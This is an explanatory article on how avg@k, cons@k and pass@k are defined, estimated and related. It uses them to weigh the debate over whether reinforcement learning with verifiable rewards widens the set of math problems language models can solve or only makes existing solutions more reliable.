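# Reading pass@k, avg@k and cons@k together when judging reinforcement-learning gains on math benchmarks

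## What avg@k, cons@k and pass@k each count

Avg@k, cons@k and pass@k score a language model that has attempted every problem in a math benchmark k times. Avg@k is the share of all attempts that are correct. Cons@k is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one attempt is correct. Researchers compute all three from the same attempts and use them to judge whether training has made a model better at math.

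The training is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes solutions that pass the check more likely and the others less likely. The base model is the model before this training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a model's scores on a high-school math competition as it was trained with reinforcement learning. Its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the trained model's most common answer to each problem was graded instead, it scored 86.7%. Both of the trained model's scores are correct, even though they are almost nine points apart on the same exam.

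### From a problem to a checked answer

The competition was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Each paper has fifteen questions and a three-hour limit, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Two papers a year make a 30-problem benchmark. Whole-number answers are easy to grade, and this range leaves 999 possible wrong answers to each question, which matters a good deal for cons@k.

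A model writes its solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software then divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and uses them to draw the next token at random (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *N-GRPO*). At a low temperature, it almost always draws the top-scoring token, and raising the temperature gives the others more of a chance. Because the draws are random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

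A sample is one complete solution drawn from the model. The model's success rate on a problem, written p, is the chance that a single sample solves it. This rate depends on the temperature as well as the model, so a score is incomplete without its sampling settings.

For AIME, the DeepSeek team drew 64 samples per problem at temperature 0.6. They decided against always taking the top-scoring token, which would avoid the randomness, because it made long solutions repeat themselves more and scores vary significantly between checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

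Next, a program extracts the final answer from each sample. Most models put it inside a \boxed{} field, a habit from mathematical typesetting. NVIDIA's documentation page *Math (natural language)* advises against other extraction rules, because many models keep using the box even when the prompt asks for something else. Some teams add fallbacks. In *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), the program looks first for the last boxed number, then for an explicit answer marker, then for the last number in the text. Finally, the program compares the extracted answer with the official one. It does not check the reasoning, so a right number reached by a bad argument counts as correct.

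### The three definitions, and n versus k

Suppose a researcher draws k samples for a problem and c of them are correct.

For avg@k, a problem with c correct answers among k samples scores c/k, and the benchmark score is the mean over all problems. It estimates the accuracy a user would get by running the model once on each problem.

For cons@k, a problem scores 1 if the most common of the model's k final answers is correct and 0 otherwise. A user can choose an answer the same way without an answer key, by running the model k times and submitting the most common result.

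For pass@k, the problem contributes 1 if c is at least 1. This is the score a user would get with k attempts and a perfect judge to pick out a correct one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call that judge an oracle. Automatic tests can serve as the oracle for the computer programs they were scoring, but on a math exam only the answer key can. Their best model produced a working program within 100 samples on 77.5% of problems. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average token probability, without running the tests, it worked on 44.5%.

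The number of samples the researcher draws per problem is n, and the number of attempts the metric is defined for is k, which can be anything up to n. The distinction hardly matters for avg@k, because drawing more samples only makes the estimate of the same success rates more precise. For cons@k and pass@k, changing k changes the quantity being measured. Pass@2 and pass@64 are different quantities, for example, and a researcher with 64 samples per problem can estimate both.

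### Estimating pass@k from n samples

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples and see whether any is correct. Chen and colleagues found that this method can have high variance. They instead drew n = 200 samples per problem and used a now-standard formula to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

The derivation is short. If the success rate is p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the true value is

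pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

The researcher does not know p, only that c of the n samples were correct. Now take any group of k samples out of the n. Before anyone looks at the results, the chance that all k are wrong is (1−p)^k, and this holds for every such group. The expected share of all-wrong groups is therefore also (1−p)^k. (The groups overlap, but an average of expectations does not require independence.) Once the results are in, this share is easy to count. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k samples from n, and the all-wrong groups are the ones that come entirely from the n−c wrong samples, of which there are C(n−c,k). Hence the estimator

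1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k),

with C(n−c,k) equal to 0 when there are fewer than k wrong samples. Its expected value is exactly 1 − (1−p)^k for any n ≥ k, which is what statisticians mean by unbiased. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by summing over the possible values of c.

Putting the observed rate c/n straight into the formula, as 1 − (1−c/n)^k, underestimates pass@k on average. If p = 1/2 and n = k = 2, the true pass@2 is 75%. The observed rate is 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the estimate is 0, 75% or 100%, with a mean of 62.5%. It is too low because the calculation amounts to drawing k samples with replacement, which can pick the same failure twice. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k. Two equally good models would therefore get different scores on average if they were scored with different n.

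At k = 1 the estimator reduces to c/n, which is why many papers call the average "pass@1". At k = n it gives 1 if any sample is correct and 0 if none is.

Voting scores can also be averaged over groups of samples. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) defines its majority-vote score at k as the expected result of a vote among k samples drawn from the n. This score has no equally simple formula because it depends on every answer, not just on c.

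### Four problems, eight samples each

Suppose a researcher draws eight samples for each of a benchmark's four problems. Problems 2 and 3 each have five wrong samples. On problem 2, the wrong samples give four different answers, one of them twice. On problem 3, they all give the same answer.

| Problem | Correct samples | Wrong answers, by group size | avg@8 | cons@8, most common answer | cons@8, more than half | pass@8 | pass@2 |
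|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.643 |
| 4 | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 14 of 32 | | 43.75% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 57.1% |

The pass@2 entries come from the estimator. Eight samples make C(8,2) = 28 pairs, and the five wrong ones make C(5,2) = 10 all-wrong pairs, so 18 of the 28 pairs contain a correct sample. (The shortcut would give 55.5% for the benchmark instead of 57.1%.)

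Cons@8 has two columns because there are two rules for deciding a vote. Under the plurality rule the most common answer wins, while under the strict-majority rule an answer must come from more than half the samples. The correct answer to problem 2 has three of the eight votes, which is a plurality but not a strict majority. The same 32 samples therefore give a cons@8 of 50% under the plurality rule and 25% under the strict-majority rule.

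Problems 2 and 3 have the same number of correct samples, so they get the same avg@8, pass@8 and strict-majority scores, which depend only on c. Of these scores, only the plurality vote depends on what the wrong answers were. Anyone who saved the count of correct samples but threw away the answers can therefore recompute everything in the table except the plurality column.

### What the definitions force

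Some relations between the numbers hold for every model and every benchmark, provided that all the scores come from the same k samples.

Avg@k can never exceed pass@k. A problem with no correct samples adds nothing to either score, and a problem with c correct samples out of k, where c is at least 1, adds c/k to avg@k and 1 to pass@k.

Cons@k can never exceed pass@k, because a vote can only return an answer that at least one sample gave. The same is true of any other way of choosing among the samples, so *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* treats pass@n as the ceiling for every method of aggregating n samples.

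Cons@k can't exceed pass@k when both are computed from the same k samples, but it can when the sample counts differ. Suppose 10 of 64 samples are correct and the other 54 each give a different wrong answer. The vote over all 64 picks the correct answer, so the problem counts fully in cons@64, while its pass@8 is about 76%. A paper could therefore correctly report a cons@64 higher than its pass@8.

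Under the strict-majority rule, cons@k is at most twice avg@k, because a problem counts in cons@k only if c is more than k/2, which means its score in avg@k is more than one half. If a paper reports an avg@k of 20% and a cons@k of 50% on the same samples, the vote must have been decided by plurality.

Plurality voting has no such bound. With 64 samples, two correct answers win the vote if the 62 wrong ones all differ. On that problem, avg@64 is about 3% and cons@64 is 100%, a ratio of 32, and the ratio grows with k. AIME does impose a loose limit of 1,000 on the ratio, because the most common of its 1,000 possible answers must take at least a thousandth of the valid votes.

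Under both rules, avg@k also sets a lower bound on cons@k. When the correct answer doesn't win the vote, it has at most half the samples. So avg@k is at most (1 + cons@k)/2, which means cons@k is at least 2·avg@k − 1. If avg@k is 90%, for example, cons@k is at least 80%. If avg@k is below 50%, the bound is negative and therefore no constraint, and cons@k can be well below avg@k.

Example output from NVIDIA's evaluation software shows the usual ordering on AIME 2025, with eight samples for each of 30 problems. The average was 11.67%, because 28 of 240 samples were correct. The vote scored 20.00%, because it was right on six problems, and pass@8 was 26.67%, because eight problems had at least one correct sample.

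### How each number responds to a small gain

These relations allow the three scores to move by very different amounts. *FIPO* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning algorithms on AIME 2024 with 32 samples per problem. The newer algorithm scores 6 points higher on avg@32 (56% vs. 50%), 13 points higher on cons@32 (73% vs. 60%) and 3 points higher on pass@32 (83% vs. 80%). AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the cons@32 gain is four problems and the pass@32 gain is one. Chance may explain some of these differences, but the three gains would not have to match even with perfect measurement.

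If training raises the success rate on one problem by a very small amount, the size of each metric's rise relative to that increase depends on how often a single sample decides the result.

Each of the k samples counts for 1/k of avg@k. If p, the probability that a single sample is correct, rises by one percentage point on a problem, that problem's expected avg@k therefore rises by k × 1/k = 1 point, whatever the starting value of p.

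In pass@k, turning one wrong sample into a correct one changes the result only if the other k−1 samples are all wrong. That happens with probability (1−p)^(k−1). Any of the k samples could be the one that turns, so the response is

k(1−p)^(k−1).

For a vote, take an odd number of samples, 2m+1, and suppose that only two answers ever come up, the correct one and a single wrong one. One sample then decides the vote only if the other 2m split evenly, and the response is

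(2m+1) · C(2m,m) · (p(1−p))^m.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives both expressions in a more general form, where the vote succeeds once the correct answer appears in some fixed number of samples. Setting that number to m+1 gives the formula above.

The numbers for k = 64, with a vote of 65 to keep the count odd, are:

| Success rate p | avg@64 | pass@64 | Two-answer vote of 65 |
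|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 34 | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Pass@64 barely changes with further improvement on a problem the model already solves half the time, and the two-answer vote barely changes while p stays well above or well below 1/2. If a problem's success rate goes from 1% to 2%, its pass@64 goes from 47% to 73%, its average rises by one percentage point, and its majority vote is still wrong. Ousherovitch and Tewari give the example of raising a success rate from 50% to 90%, which barely changes pass@100 because success was already almost certain.

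None of the metrics is more sensitive than the others overall. Each one rises from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, so its weights average 1 over that range, and a metric that responds strongly in one part must respond weakly in another. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows this for pass@k, whose weight k(1−p)^(k−1) is a probability density that concentrates near zero as k grows. *RSPO* (2025), a paper on training models directly for pass@k, identifies the region where this weight exceeds 1, meaning that pass@k responds more than avg@k does. For k = 64, the region ends at a success rate of about 6.4%. With two possible answers, a majority vote over 65 samples responds more than avg@k at success rates between roughly 38% and 62%.

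The vote formula is exact for a strict-majority vote with an odd number of samples, whatever the wrong answers are, because only c matters. For a plurality vote, it is exact only when all the wrong answers are the same. When they differ, the tipping point falls to the success rate at which the correct answer is as likely as the most common wrong one. In Ousherovitch and Tewari's illustration, a success rate of 35% is probably enough to win if the most common wrong answer has 10%. Depending on the problem, a plurality vote can therefore be sensitive to small changes in the success rate at almost any level, which is partly why average and majority accuracy can move in opposite directions.

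Ordinary RLVR optimizes the same kind of average that avg@k measures. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the RLVR objective as the expected reward of the model's own responses. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that is the mean success rate on the training problems.

Training with other weights shifts the scores accordingly. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on known answers from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and scaled each training update by a version of the pass@k weight. With the weight set for 64 attempts, pass@64 was 67.6%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, while single-sample accuracy was 13.5%, compared with 15.8%. The standard errors are about two points on each score, so the gain in pass@64 is much clearer than the drop in single-sample accuracy, but both changes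 are in the direction the formulas suggest.

The same effect appears in a milder form with small sampling budgets. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) reports a training method whose benefit appears most clearly in pass@12, and attributes this to the method helping most on problems the model had been failing outright. If one problem in 30 goes from no correct samples to one in twelve, pass@12 rises by 3.3 points and avg@12 by 0.3.

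### Names, ties and missing answers

Published tables do not use these names consistently. The average is called avg@k, mean@k or pass@1. *HippoSpark* (2026) calls it "avg pass@1", and NVIDIA's output labels it "pass@1[8]", with the number of samples in brackets. Zhu and colleagues label three neighbouring columns "@1", "@16" and "@32", but the first is an average over 32 samples and the other two are pass@16 and pass@32. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) explicitly warns in its appendix against confusing avg@16 with pass@16, and reports a model that scores 82.29% on avg@16 and 93.33% on pass@16.

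*Sequent-Prover* (2026) adds pass^n, written with a caret, for the chance that all n samples are correct. In the four-problem example above, pass^8 is 25% and pass@8 is 75%.

Names for the voting metric are more confusing, because cons@k, maj@k and "majority vote" can each mean either plurality or strict majority. Dragoi and colleagues note that both rules are in use, and use "maj" for strict majority and "cons" for the most common answer. *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, a documentation page for the language-model testing toolkit AISBench, instead defines cons@k as requiring a strict majority (c > k/2). *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* explicitly uses "majority vote" to mean plurality. If a paper does not give its rule, the factor-of-two bound can sometimes show that it used plurality, but can never confirm a strict majority.

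The AISBench page also has a table that matches combinations of the three scores to diagnoses, where "high" means above 0.8 and "low" means below 0.5. One row lists "Low pass@k, Low avg@n, High cons@k" as a sign of systematic bias, but no model can get this combination of scores. A problem that counts in cons@k has more than half its samples correct, so it also counts in pass@k, and the same page states that pass@k is never below the other two. The row may be meant for a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer, but AISBench's cons@k measures correct majorities, not agreement, so such a model would score low on all three. Detecting this kind of bias requires looking at the wrong answers themselves.

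The page also recommends drawing many more samples (n) than k to steady the pass@k estimate, but the toolkit uses one setting for both n and k. The estimate for each problem then only shows whether any sample was correct, without the steadiness that extra samples would provide.

Cons@k also needs a rule for ties. If four of eight samples give the correct answer and four agree on a wrong one, *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* scores the problem as one half, the expected result of picking among the tied answers at random. *Sequent-Prover* requires a strict majority and counts the tie as a failure. The choice matters most at small k. With two samples and random tie-breaking, a vote is no better than a single sample, because it either returns the answer both samples share or picks one of the two at random. Under a strict majority, both samples must be correct, so a problem with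 a 50% success rate scores 25%.

Some samples yield no answer, for instance because the solution hits the length limit. Such a sample counts as wrong in avg@k and cannot help pass@k. For cons@k, the vote may either ignore blanks or count them as an answer. Suppose that of eight samples two are correct, one is wrong and five are blank. If the vote ignores blanks, as in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion*, the correct answer wins by two votes to one. If blanks count as a shared answer, they win and the problem is marked wrong. It is also marked wrong if the correct answer needs a strict majority of all eight samples. NVIDIA's software reports the share of missing answers in a separate column. In the AIME 2025 run above it was 0.42%, or one sample in 240, too few to matter. Without that column, a reader cannot tell whether cons@k rose because the mathematics improved or because more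 solutions finished within the length limit.

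## The case for judging reinforcement learning by pass@k at large k

Ordinary RLVR trains a model to raise its average score, so a higher average afterwards is expected. Some researchers think this leaves open the more interesting question of whether the trained model can solve any problems that the base model could not. On their view, avg@k measures how often a model succeeds, and only pass@k at large k shows which problems it can solve at all. If training has taught a model new ways to reason, it should solve more problems than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem.

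### An early result from DeepSeekMath

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm behind most of the experiments below. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of solutions, makes those that score above the group's average more likely, and makes the rest less likely. In a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions, GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

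To find out why this had worked, they sampled the model before and after training at temperature 0.7 and compared cons@k (which they call Maj@K) and pass@k. Training raised cons@k on both benchmarks but did not raise pass@k. They tentatively concluded that reinforcement learning had made correct answers more likely when they were already among the model's likely outputs, and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities".

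They suspected their own recipe because the training questions all came from the earlier fine-tuning stage and the solutions came from plain random sampling, so the model had little chance to run into anything new. The rewards also came from a second model trained to score solutions, not directly from an answer checker, so the method was not quite RLVR.

### The curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the observation into a general test of RLVR. They count a problem as within a model's "reasoning boundary" if at least one of k samples solves it, and ask whether RLVR expands that boundary. They decided against majority voting because it can discard a correct answer that the model found. They also say that they are not using pass@k to measure practical usefulness.

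Their main math experiments compare base models with versions that another group had trained using GRPO. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 at 8 billion. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Training started directly from the pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, a setup known as zero RL.

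The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC23 and AIME 2024. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature was 0.6. Top-p was 0.95, which limited the choice of each token to the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME. On OlympiadBench they drew 128 from the Qwen models and 1,024 from LLaMA.

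The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128, which is roughly 24 of the benchmark's 272 problems. On AIME 2024, two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, which still overtook them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass the tests, and in math problems with images.

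### How the average can rise while coverage falls

Two problems are enough to make the pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.05. Training raises the first probability to 0.80 and lowers the second to 0. The average rises from 17.5% to 40%, so the training looks successful by avg@k.

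| k | Base model pass@k | Trained model pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model can never score above 50%, because it can solve only one of the two problems, and it gets close to that score within four attempts. The base model usually needs more attempts to solve the first problem but can also solve the second, so it scores higher from k = 5 onwards.

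On a real benchmark, the same thing happens when training makes the model solve many problems reliably but stops it from solving a smaller number. Yue and colleagues plotted how often Qwen2.5-7B solved each Minerva problem before and after training. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero.

They also tracked this over a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on those problems, 821 held-out ones and MATH500.

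| Training step | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. The held-out results are stronger evidence for judging by pass@k at large k, because over the same steps pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4.

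The trained model did better earlier in the run. At step 150, its pass@256 was within a point of the base model's on both sets of Omni-MATH problems and a point higher on MATH500. When Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six algorithms, all six trained models finished slightly ahead of it on MATH500 at k = 256, and three did so on the held-out problems. The margins are small (at most 1.2 points), and MATH500 leaves little room for gains above 96%. Still, for these runs it is safer to say that RLVR failed to widen coverage than that it always narrowed it.

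### Were the solutions there already?

A trained model could have a lower pass@k than its base model and still have learned to solve some new problems, if it forgot how to solve a larger number of old ones. Yue and colleagues therefore checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a similar comparison on about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model also solved.

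Next, they asked whether the trained model's solutions would look unusual to the base model. For this they used perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a probability of one half on (geometric) average, and lower values mean more predictable text. The researchers took two AIME problems, drew 16 solutions to each from both models, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. To the base model, in other words, they were fairly typical text.

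The perplexity result is suggestive, but it covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would choose once in a thousand tries. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%, even though it makes the solution a thousand times less likely. The overlap in solved problems is better evidence that the base model could solve the problems the trained model solves.

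If the base model's coverage is the ceiling, the sampling-efficiency gap measures how far RLVR falls short of it. Yue and colleagues define this gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A gap of zero would mean that the trained model solves in one attempt everything the base model solves in 256. On the held-out problems, they report gaps from 42.6 points for the best algorithm to 43.9 for GRPO, although their table of scores implies a wider range, from 41.0 to 45.3. The base model's own gap was 58.9, so by this measure each of the six algorithms closed less than a third of it.

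Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they plotted. This shows that training can raise pass@k at large k. If no kind of training could, a flat result for RLVR would mean little. They take the difference to mean that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a teacher but not from its own samples alone.

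The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, and the selection committee called it a "critically important negative finding".

### Why ordinary rewards seldom lift rare successes

Rewarding correct answers can neglect the problems with the most room to improve, partly because training rarely samples a correct answer to them. GRPO gives each sample an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely. If every sample in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

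Yue and colleagues' own training runs used eight samples per problem. With that group size, all eight samples are wrong 66% of the time for a problem with a 5% success rate, and 99.2% of the time for one with a 0.1% success rate. The problems that determine pass@256 therefore usually provide no training signal.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a further reason, which applies even when a rare solution does turn up. They worked with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a model can't earn a reward by reaching the right number by luck. They trained a proof-writing model with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, drawing 32 samples for each, and tested it on 200 others. Pass@k improved for k from 1 to 16, but the gain shrank as k increased further, and at large k (they went up to 512) the trained model did worse than its base model.

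Their explanation starts from the fact that pass@k at large k responds mostly to problems the model rarely solves. GRPO limits how far one update can usefully raise a solution's probability, typically to about 1.2 times its old value. That increase adds 6.7 points to pass@512 on a problem with a success rate of 1/512, and almost nothing on one the model already solves half the time.

To check whether GRPO was making rare correct solutions more likely, He and colleagues then ranked the sampled proofs for each of 800 training problems by their probability under the base model. Training had usually made correct proofs more likely when they were already probable, but almost never when they were among the rarest. The researchers call this "rank bias".

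The GRPO formula does not itself favour common proofs. A 20% increase in a proof's probability counts the same whether the proof was common or rare, and for a rare proof it takes less probability away from other outputs. He and colleagues therefore attribute the preference for common proofs to the optimizer, the procedure that turns the formula into changes in the model's parameters, though they infer this more than they demonstrate it. They also found that changing the reward to favour unlikely proofs improved pass@k at large k, which supports their explanation.

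Rank bias alone would explain only why large-k scores fail to improve. For those scores to fall, the model must also lose solutions it used to find. This is consistent with the same experiments, where the model produced fewer distinct proofs as ordinary GRPO went on.

In He and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the base model prevented the loss, but the trained model did not improve much over the base model. Yue and colleagues tried a much weaker penalty and found that pass@128 was far lower than with no penalty. It is not clear why the two results disagree.

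### The yardstick in later work

In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on GSM8K with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. That model was already instruction-tuned, so this was not zero RL.

| k | Base model pass@k | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.8 | 78.7 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| 32 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
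| 64 | 87.7 | 86.8 |
| 128 | 91.4 | 88.4 |

The trained model leads the base model by almost 15 points at k = 8 but trails it by 3 points at k = 128. Going from 8 attempts to 128 raises the base model's score by 27.6 points and the trained model's by only 9.7. Guo and colleagues attribute this kind of result to GRPO starting every solution from the beginning. Most solutions then follow paths the model has already mastered, and few reach the unusual later steps where it might find something new. Their variant, which restarts from partway through failed solutions, stayed ahead of the base model at every k in the table.

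*MATH-Beyond* consists of ordinary high-school competition problems selected because common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail on them even with large sampling budgets. Because the base models score near zero, a good pass@k after training would be direct evidence of wider coverage, with no need to check where the pass@k curves cross. Two models trained with reinforcement learning, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, did poorly on it at pass@1024.

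### What the view has to assume

The argument treats a problem that a model misses in all k samples as one it cannot solve, so the conclusion depends heavily on k. The project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives an example. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained with reinforcement learning, had reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its base model missed in 64 samples. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the base model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120.

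This supports their claim about base models, but the same standard has to apply to trained ones. If training in the two-problem example had lowered the second success rate to 0.01 instead of 0, the base model would still have overtaken the trained model at k = 5, but the trained model would have solved both problems with enough samples. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to set a sampling budget beyond which a success no longer counts as something the model "can" do.

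Yue and colleagues choose sampling budgets that are practical to run. On their project page, they argue that reinforcement learning might come across a correct answer over millions of samples if the base model finds it once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries, but almost certainly won't if the chance is one in ten billion. By this reasoning, pass@k at a feasible k is a rough guide to which correct answers are within reach of training.

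The case also depends on pass@k counting real solutions rather than lucky guesses, even though the grader checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read a subset of the solutions by hand to check for such guesses. The sampling settings must not favour either model, which they tested by raising the trained model's temperature.

The largest assumption is that these experiments are representative of RLVR. In The Decoder's report on the study, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects that training on GSM8K and MATH is too narrow to show the fundamental limits of reinforcement learning. Yue replies that the study concerned zero RL, and that OpenAI's models probably had additional fine-tuning and distillation. In slides for their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues add a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely with RLVR, and report the same pattern. Even so,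 they limit their conclusion to "current RLVR" and state on the project page that more data and larger models could change the outcome.

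## The case for judging it by the average answer or by the majority answer

Yue and colleagues say that they do not use pass@k to measure practical usefulness. Other researchers think a score should measure usefulness, and so should reflect the answer a user receives. If a model solves a problem once in 64 samples, pass@64 counts the problem as solved. But a user without an answer key cannot pick out the correct sample, and one who reads a sample at random has a 1.6% chance of getting the right answer.

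The argument applies when the user cannot check answers. A programmer with automatic tests, or a mathematician who writes proofs in Lean, can discard the failed attempts and keep one that passes, so pass@k is a realistic score for them. Someone who asks a model for a number usually has no such check, so the relevant score is avg@k if they run the model once, or cons@k if they take a majority vote over many runs.

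### The average as what one query delivers

Most people run a model once per question, so the average is the more practical number. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) train models to raise pass@k in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, but even they call pass@1 the more important metric in practical applications. Ordinary RLVR also maximizes the average, so measuring it on new problems tests whether the intended improvement extends beyond the training set.

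*Transform-Augmented GRPO Improves Pass@k* (Le, Mroueh and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that can raise pass@k much more than the average score. The method uses GPT-4 to rewrite each training problem in three ways, and computes rewards by comparing the model's solutions across all four versions. On AMC12, the qualifying contest for AIME, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 79.7% on pass@32, compared with 69.9% for ordinary GRPO, but its average was 31.2%, compared with 31.9%. Across two models and six benchmarks, the method changed pass@32 by +1.5 to +9.8 points and the average by −1.2 to +3.0, so someone who asks each question once would hardly notice the improvement.

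Le and colleagues defend pass@k by arguing that people often regenerate a response when the first one fails. This argument holds only if users can tell that the first response failed, and it supports a small k, since few people will regenerate a response a thousand times. A very large k also gives credit for lucky guesses. On AIME, a program that guessed uniformly at random among the 1,000 possible answers would solve about 3% of problems within 32 tries and about 64% within 1,024.

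But readers can't tell from a higher average what changed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) splits gains into three parts. The first is finishing in time, since models often run out of tokens before they reach an answer. The second is reliability, meaning more frequent success on problems the model could already solve. The third is reach, which comes from problems that one model can solve but the other always gets wrong, even though it finishes every sample. The paper finds that reinforcement learning on final answers rarely adds reach.

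With one sample per problem, the average equals the share of samples that finish times the accuracy of those that do. Suppose half of a model's samples finish and 80% of those are correct. If training raises the finishing rate to 70% and changes nothing else, the average rises from 40% to 56%. The user gets more correct answers, which is all the argument from use requires, but the 16-point gain doesn't show that the model has become better at mathematics.

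### Should a model train on pass@k?

Someone who cares only about the average could still train on pass@k, hoping that a model that explores more will end up with a higher average. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues against this and concludes that pass@k is a diagnostic, not an objective.

The argument starts from a single problem with success rate p. Training algorithms follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. Since pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, the chain rule gives

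gradient of pass@k = k(1−p)^(k−1) × gradient of p.

The factor in front is the same weight that earlier described how much pass@k responds to a small gain. It is never negative, so on any one problem, training for pass@k pushes the model in the same direction as training for the average, and only the size of the push differs.

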